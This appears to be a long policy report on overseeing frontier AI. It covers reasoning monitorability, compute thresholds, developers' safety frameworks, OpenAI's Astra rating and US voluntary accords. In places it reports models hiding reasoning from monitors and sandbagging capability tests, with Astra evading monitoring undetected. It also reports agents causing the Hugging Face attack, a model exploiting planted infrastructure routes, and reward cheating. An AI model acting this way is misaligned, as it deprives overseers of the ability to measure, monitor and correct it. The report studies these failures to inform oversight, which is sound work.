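OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they scale, because some changes to a model's architecture improve its reasoning without text (Pachocki, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Other experts are less sure that hidden reasoning will become dominant. The UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for a report on oversight, and *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists this question among their main disagreements.

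Losing the text might matter less if developers could read the model's internal activity instead. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tried to detect when small language models had relied on a hint in the question. Some models reasoned in text and others in hidden states. A detector trained on the models' internal activity worked fairly consistently for both kinds. How well monitoring worked depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was visible.

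This is encouraging, but the models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers trained the detector on labelled examples of the behaviour they were looking for. A developer worried about a kind of deception it has never seen has no such examples.

A guideline can still apply after a change of architecture if it states the purpose of monitoring as well as the method. For example, it could require developers to plant examples of forbidden behaviour in realistic tasks and show that their monitors catch a stated share, rather than require them to read the chain of thought. If the monitors catch a smaller share with a new model, the developer must find another method or restrict what the model can do. Developers should also avoid punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because training may then teach it to hide its intentions rather than change its behaviour.

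### Compute thresholds

Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. Compute thresholds rely on this pattern, which may also change. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. California's law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

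A common approximation for the computation used in pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the EU's compute threshold after about 17 trillion tokens and California's after about 170 trillion. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and a regulator can check the result against the number of chips and the length of the run. Testing for dangerous capabilities takes much longer and requires an existing model.

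However, a fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the cost of developing a given capability has historically fallen quickly. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the computation needed for it falls threefold each year. After *t* years, another developer needs only 10<sup>26</sup>/3<sup>*t*</sup> operations. This is about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three, so the computation needed falls below even the EU's threshold in little more than two years. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

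Computation spent after training weakens the connection further. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the same 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations to write ten million tokens. Suppose one attempt of that length at breaking into a network succeeds 1% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

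1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%.

All 300 attempts together take 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, less than 0.01% of the EU's threshold, and neither law counts the computation customers use to run a finished model. Real attempts are less independent than assumed here, because a model may repeat the same mistake, but an attacker who keeps trying can still get much more from a model than a single test would suggest.

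Better software around the model has a similar effect. When the institute improved the tools and instructions it gave one model for hacking tasks, the model succeeded just as often with about 13% as many tokens.

A rule based on capability, like the thresholds in companies' own policies, applies whether training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations or 10<sup>27</sup>. But it is only as reliable as the tests of capability, and models can deliberately underperform on them. The institute found that some models did so when told to, although by late 2025 it had not found any that did so unprompted.

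It makes sense to use a compute threshold to decide which developers must run the tests, and the results to decide which safeguards they need. To catch models trained with less compute than the threshold, a regulator could also require tests of any model that matches the general benchmark scores of models already known to be dangerous. The EU has some of this flexibility, since the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk and can change the threshold.

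### How practical knowledge gets shared

Developers learn some lessons only by training or running a model, and other developers have few ways to hear about them. Developers can share these lessons by publishing a training log. In 2022 Meta released the logbook kept by the engineers who trained its large language model OPT-175B. It records hardware failures, sudden jumps in the training error and dozens of restarts, details that research papers usually leave out. Frontier developers rarely publish anything as candid about their current models.

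Incident databases cover more organisations in less detail. Many entries come from news reports, which may describe the harm without identifying the code or reward change that caused it. Developers can learn about a type of failure from such an entry, but it gives them little help in preventing it.

Companies can learn more through exchanges with each other. OpenAI found that Anthropic's tests covered some situations outside OpenAI's usual research, such as whistleblowing. A company can also test its rivals' public models without an agreement. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers to look for models that complied with harmful requests or pursued aims of their own. But without cooperation, testers cannot see a rival's training data, internal monitoring or failed releases.

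Sharing software may be the most practical way to carry safety lessons from one system to another. Microsoft has released PyRIT, the tool its red team uses to automate attacks, and Srinivasan and colleagues released the program they used to run their agent teams. Other developers can run the tests on their own systems instead of guessing whether the published results apply.

Developers have reasons to keep a model's full reasoning secret. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information, so Davies and Bearman propose giving it only to qualified outsiders. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each disclosed some evidence about how well monitoring works, but none had disclosed everything on Davies and Bearman's list. Even people who favour openness face pressure to withhold information. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra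 appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report changes like those in Astra. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor, but has said much less about the design that may be responsible.

Legal liability also discourages candour, because a frank account of a failure can become evidence in a lawsuit. American aviation partly solves this by letting pilots report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI companies could set up a similar system, but they would need a government to offer the legal protection.

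Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Exchanging test methods or details of a security flaw is unlikely to cause trouble, whereas an agreement to delay new models could look like a cartel even if its purpose is safety. Companies can reduce this risk by sending technical reports to an independent body and keeping prices and launch plans out of them. They would probably want an assurance from the competition authorities before agreeing to a joint delay.

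## What do developers' own safety frameworks require?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies have published one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, all twelve explain how the company will update its policy, but only eight set out conditions for halting development.

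The frameworks have much the same structure. They differ mainly in how much freedom the company keeps when a test goes badly.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because one of its strictest rules first became relevant in 2026. Other frameworks broadly share its six steps.

The first step is to name a dangerous capability. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be measurable, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the list in 2025 and now handles it through its usage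 rules.

Next, the company sets capability thresholds. It rates a model High for hacking if the model removes bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

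OpenAI then evaluates the model, starting with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, experts can investigate further. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because an attacker would try to do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

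The fourth step is to apply safeguards. A model rated High needs protection against misuse before release, and strong security for its weights. If the rating is for hacking, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, but no outsider has a vote.

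Finally, the company reviews its safeguards and the framework itself. OpenAI re-examines safeguards when it has evidence that they are not working and "periodically" reviews its list of tracked dangers.

### A model reaches the Critical threshold

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for its next model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that such monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

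OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so staff built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

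Experts then tested the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. These results are alarming, but they do not provide a number to compare with the threshold of "many" well-defended systems. OpenAI's experts made the cautious decision and judged the evidence sufficient, but another company with the same results and threshold could have decided differently.

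OpenAI also published test results for its safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, staff gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and planted tempting routes into the surrounding infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried those routes in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

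The framework worked in that a test result led to delays, stronger security and restricted access. But it does not define "sufficiently". According to the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version's sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". An outsider cannot tell from the framework whether OpenAI would have released Astra with a refusal rate of 80%.

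The rule on halting development is just as hard to apply. OpenAI had expected to revise its framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing the revision as future work. It only partly paused training after the Hugging Face attack, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this counts as halting development depends on when OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, and the framework gives no test for that.

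Another problem with starting from evaluations is that a model may underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to do this and evade monitoring, it could do so undetected. The framework's answer is to assume a cautious upper bound when testers cannot overcome this behaviour, but staff would first have to suspect that the model was underperforming.

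### Where the three leading frameworks differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cover similar ground to OpenAI's, with some important differences.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, stealth |
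| Safeguards | Keeps current protections at least as strong, and recommends further measures for the whole industry | Before release for High, during development for Critical | Chosen case by case, with a safety case at the critical levels |
| Internal deployment | Publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds | Safeguards before large-scale use of a model rated High for hacking | Review before high-risk use, for AI research and misalignment dangers only |
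| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Outside review | Compulsory in narrow circumstances | When OpenAI thinks it warranted and it is available and feasible | Where appropriate |
| Effect of rivals' behaviour | Some promises to delay apply only if rivals are behind or equally careful | May lower safeguards under three conditions | May count rivals' weak safeguards when judging risk |

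Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking, even though the company restricted its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic says the framework covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with others elsewhere. A developer can take precautions that its framework does not require, but outsiders cannot use the framework to predict those precautions.

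All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and two of them give figures. One of Anthropic's tests is whether progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year and make training three times as efficient, that is a ninefold improvement a year, and doubling the speed would make it 9 × 9 = 81-fold. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is whether a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. A threefold speedup could therefore meet Anthropic's test but not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's lower threshold requires progress to be "substantially accelerating", without a figure.

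Numerical thresholds still leave some cases unclear. In July Anthropic had to clarify that its threshold would not be met if AI were doing much of the research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were slowing. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The Hugging Face attack shows a gap in Google DeepMind's rules on internal deployment. If one of its models reaches the hacking threshold, the company has to reduce the risk of misuse before releasing the model externally, but not before using it internally. It argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse the model. But OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack without a malicious employee. Google DeepMind partly covers this danger with a separate threshold for stealth, which requires regular assessments of whether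 a model could undermine human control. This threshold belongs to a new class of earlier warning levels that *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as one of the two main changes in the April update.

Anthropic's framework requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, a review happens if Anthropic chooses or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, asks for one. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its individual reviewers may not have close personal ties to anyone there. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A separate outside check, about once a year, covers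 only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

OpenAI promises less in its framework but has gone further in practice. In November, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The 2025 framework does not require this programme, so OpenAI could end it without amending the framework.

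The frameworks also let companies take their rivals into account. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly discloses the change, and it stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's stated policy was stricter before 2025, when it said it would not release any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025).

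Google DeepMind's framework gives the company more discretion. It may judge that a release adds little risk because similar models with weaker safeguards are already public, and it may accept security for a model's weights that only matches what others apply to similar models. Suppose three companies block 95% of attempts to get help with hacking and a fourth blocks 60%. OpenAI's clause would require OpenAI to block more than 60%, while Google DeepMind could treat the fourth company's weak filter as a reason to think that another imperfect one would do little extra harm. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful developer would gradually set the standard for all of them.

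### Scoring twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed attempt to grade these policies. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI turned established practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking into 65 weighted criteria for AI developers. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself. The researchers scored twelve companies on every criterion, and for each of the 780 scores they published the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

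Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are for the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own.

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet listed, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many promises contained phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", particularly where a company might have to stop development.

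The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% on security and 0% on audits, and another scores 20% and 60%. If the two criteria have equal weight, both companies average 40%, but combining the better score on each gives an average of 70%. Across all 65 criteria, this combined score was 54%, three times the median.

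One objection is that the study measures a young field by the standards of much older ones. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, and nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a language model will help cause a catastrophe. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. There is also little direct evidence that aviation's software standards work, so a low score does not show that a company's models are dangerous.

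The objection is stronger for risk analysis than for governance. In risk analysis, the combined best practices scored only 39%, which suggests that the methods are still immature. In governance, the combined best practices scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Developers can appoint a risk officer or give their auditors a role without any new science, and some had already adopted such practices. The researchers add that AI developers may need to be more proactive than older industries, because some failures could be too large or irreversible to learn from.

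The study has other limits. It grades companies' written policies, and a company might do more or less than its policy promises. It records whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and some scoring is subjective. The 54% figure shows only that each practice is feasible for at least one company, and adopting all of them at once might be much more expensive.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3

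Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, loosened its central promise soon afterwards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI, the first version had explicitly required Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

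Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it recommends that developers of AI that can automate research have security that can withstand even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects to work towards such security, but does not make further development conditional on achieving it.

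In exchange, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals that the company says are not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. Each report covers its models' capabilities, its safeguards and whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

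Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its other reason is that detailed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. Similar concerns had already led it, in October 2024, to stop specifying its tests in advance and to allow six months of improvements to a trained model, instead of three, before a full reassessment.

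Critics such as Zvi have reason to complain about the abandoned commitments. Anthropic gave up the promise even though it concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Any developer can make the same argument about its own rivals. If they all do, none will pause, even when all of them would have preferred to.

Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay development if it cannot. These promises are weaker than they sound because companies keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions apply.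 In April it added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to.

The best defence of version 3 is that it is more honest. A developer may not keep a promise to stop regardless of competition once it faces real competitive pressure, and outsiders who relied on that promise would have planned badly. They could also learn more about a model's dangers from the Risk Reports than from the old policy. But version 3 is much less useful for predicting decisions, because readers can mainly expect an explanation if the safeguards are not ready, rather than the pause they could expect under earlier versions.

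### Limits on the pace of development

A company that will slow down only when its rivals do needs a limit that applies to every company. In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed such a limit.

Dario Amodei's proposal, described earlier, is a legal waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build its successor. The length of the period is easy to measure, but the uses it forbids are harder to define. For example, an engineer might use the new model to fix a data-processing program that researchers later use to train the next one.

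In a post on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people's own capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be dangerous, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

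Such a limit needs a yardstick. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next probabilities of *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>*N*</sub>, then

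perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that no model may go below without adequate safeguards.

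Perplexity is far easier to measure than the ability to break into "many" well-defended systems. The test needs no human experts, costs little, and produces the same result for anyone who runs it on the same model and text. It also avoids one weakness of compute thresholds, because a more efficient training method that improves prediction will lower perplexity even if the developer uses no more computation.

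The developers would still have to agree on a secret and recent set of texts, since a model can predict a passage almost perfectly if it saw and memorised that passage in training. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexities per token aren't directly comparable. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with a perplexity of 8, and another splits it into 150 tokens with a perplexity of 4, they predict the whole passage equally well, because 8<sup>100</sup> = 4<sup>150</sup>. Measuring the uncertainty per character instead of per token solves this problem.

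Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised more basic objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Perplexity is easy to game. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 90%. Its perplexity on that token is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The developer could adjust the reported probabilities so that the correct token gets only 50%, which raises the perplexity to 2. The model still ranks the same token first, so its answers need not get worse. A tester with full access to the probabilities could often correct for this adjustment, but not for training that makes the model do badly on the kind of text in the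 test.

The objection about reinforcement learning is more serious. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company close to the limit would have a reason to spend more on the stage in which models learn to cheat for rewards. The limit also wouldn't cover gains from better tools and repeated attempts. And because Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to human ability, someone would have to decide what level of perplexity corresponds to a given advantage over people.

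Perplexity would be a poor sole basis for a limit because, although it can be measured precisely, it is only loosely connected to danger. The capability thresholds in companies' frameworks describe the danger but leave the measurement to judgement. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that the limits Pachocki proposes could be based only "partly" on perplexity, which allows it a smaller role. A low score could trigger a full set of capability tests before the developer trains the model further. Other triggers, such as the amount of reinforcement learning, would be needed to catch dangerous models whose perplexity is not low.

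## What have governments asked of developers before legislating?

Companies wrote the frameworks described above, but governments prompted many of them. Since 2023, governments have asked developers to make public promises, submit models for review and hire auditors, mostly without a law requiring it. The requests have not become steadily stricter. In 2024 governments asked companies to say when they would stop developing a model, but the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 sets no condition for stopping.

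### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. They promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models to find weaknesses, share information about dangers with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help the public recognise AI-generated sound and images, and to publish what each model could and could not do. The other two commitments, to prioritise research on AI's risks to society and to use AI against society's greatest problems, were so general that a company could hardly break them.

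Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments covered only generative models more powerful than any then available, and the companies intended to follow them until regulation covering much the same issues took effect. The companies have since followed them very unevenly.

The UK government published nine safety practices for AI developers in October 2023, days before its AI Safety Summit. Six largely repeated the White House list. The other three were responsible capability scaling, monitoring for misuse after release, and checks on the data that goes into a model. The government also asked leading companies to publish their policies under the same nine headings, which made it easier to compare the policies and see what each company had left out.

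The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct in the same month, with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. It extended the requests beyond the US and UK, and added work on international technical standards and protection for personal data and intellectual property. Companies did not sign the code, but since 2025 they have been able to report how they apply it by answering a common questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

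The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, as saying that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had also accepted this. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to METR.

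The promise to stop that companies made in Seoul is weaker than it looks, because each company sets its own thresholds and can set them high. It is still clearer than what some companies now promise in their own policies. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals do, which is in tension with the text it accepted in Seoul.

### A voluntary review before release

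Biden also ordered developers to report very large training runs to the government, but Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, Trump signed an order that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. Officials had finished the detailed framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed to it. The administration had still not published it in September.

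Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using tests that may be classified. The models are reportedly closed-source, meaning that the developer keeps the weights, as well as state-of-the-art and a risk to national security.
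2. The developer may hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a version as close to launch-ready as possible.
3. Officials from several parts of the administration examine it in a secure environment that logs all access. The developer's own employees reportedly have only limited access in the meantime.
4. The developer decides whether to release the model. The government has no power under the order to block it.

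Such a review could be useful even without that power. If officials find that a model can break into a common operating system, they can ask the developer to wait, tell the operating system's maker about the flaw and warn other agencies. Thirty days is also a substantial delay in this industry. OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model's hacking ability.

However, the review covers only models that a developer plans to release and chooses to submit. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a review before release would not have covered that model. The limit on employees' access partly addresses the risks of internal deployment, but it takes effect only when a model is ready to launch, and staff may already have used the model for months by then.

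The framework also seems to leave out models with open weights, which anyone can download. Nolan notes that these include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies might not have joined a voluntary American scheme anyway, but the exclusion makes little sense for American open models, which need an early review more than closed ones do because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Some smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

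People with very different politics object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress co-sponsoring a frontier AI bill, wants a civilian agency to run the oversight in public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

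Thierer's description is right only if a company cannot realistically refuse. Nothing public shows that the government punishes refusal, but a company that sells to federal agencies might not want to take the risk. The secrecy makes this hard to judge. Officials have a good reason to hide test questions, because a developer could train a model on them. That reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model, the procedure for the review or the list of "trusted partners" who get early access. According to a person familiar with the White House briefing, the terms "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" had no clear definition, so even the companies at the briefing may not have known which models to submit.

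### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The US government asked more of companies in the accord of 29 September 2026 than in the June order, because the accord concerns how they control their models throughout development. Trump published the accord on Truth Social as two pages, one of them for signatures. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That name makes it sound narrower than it is, but on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

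The fullest account of the text is Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to put in place "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biological security and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
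- An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external checkers, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

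Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way, and the arrangement could have helped OpenAI in 2026. An internal team with access to every alert might have connected the July outage with the communication channel staff had seen in May. The board committee would probably have been too slow, because boards often meet only a few times a year.

An internal team also needs the authority to slow a project. Duball cites a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the attack, while executives pressed for faster testing. The accord requires companies to "empower" the team but does not specify whether the team can stop a test or a launch.

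The phrase "operating as intended" creates a bigger problem, because it lets each company decide what is intended. Suppose one company's monitor checks everything its AI agents do, and another's checks one action in fifty. If both monitors work as designed, both companies can pass the audit, even though the second will miss most of what its agents do. Financial auditors apply public accounting standards, but the accord sets no equivalent for AI. The signers agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They have since promised minimum standards, and the value of the audits depends largely on what those standards contain.

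The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", so a company can satisfy it with only one. An auditor might check that staff answered each alert on time, while an evaluator might try to get the model to build a weapon. A company needs both checks, because a model can be dangerous even if the company's procedures are good.

The auditors and evaluators report to the board committee. The accord does not require the company to publish their findings, send them to the government or delay a release because of them. It also does not define "independent". Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, for example, so he can in effect choose the directors who would oversee his decisions.

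The accord has no enforcement mechanism and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead the public.

### A flexible start or a substitute for law?

Supporters of the accord see it as a first step that companies can take now and improve later. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), called it "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead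 of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

These supporters disagree on what should come next. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the industry's leading advocate of a slowdown, stressed to reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as a success in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

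House Speaker Mike Johnson gave probably the best reason for keeping rules flexible when he said that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by a House task force on AI. If Congress had turned that report into detailed law, companies might now be following outdated rules.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejects this approach. Pascal told NPR that the "only way" to reduce AI's risks and harms to Americans is through robust legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the competition that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. The public bears the harm from those decisions, so a promise gives developers little reason to decide differently.

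"Only" is too strong. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, before any new law required it to, although bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits may have encouraged it. It now faces a class action over the attack. But Pascal is right about the incentives. Under the accord, a company still loses customers to rivals if it delays a model because of a bad audit, and faces no penalty if it ignores the audit.

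Johnson's argument is also a weak objection to making this accord compulsory. The accord's four layers name no test, threshold or technology, so new models are unlikely to make them obsolete soon. The signers say they will implement the layers whether or not the law requires it. Congress could require the four layers by law and leave the technical standards to a body that can revise them. This would make it somewhat harder for companies to abandon the audits without much limiting their freedom to improve them.

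### China's binding interim rules

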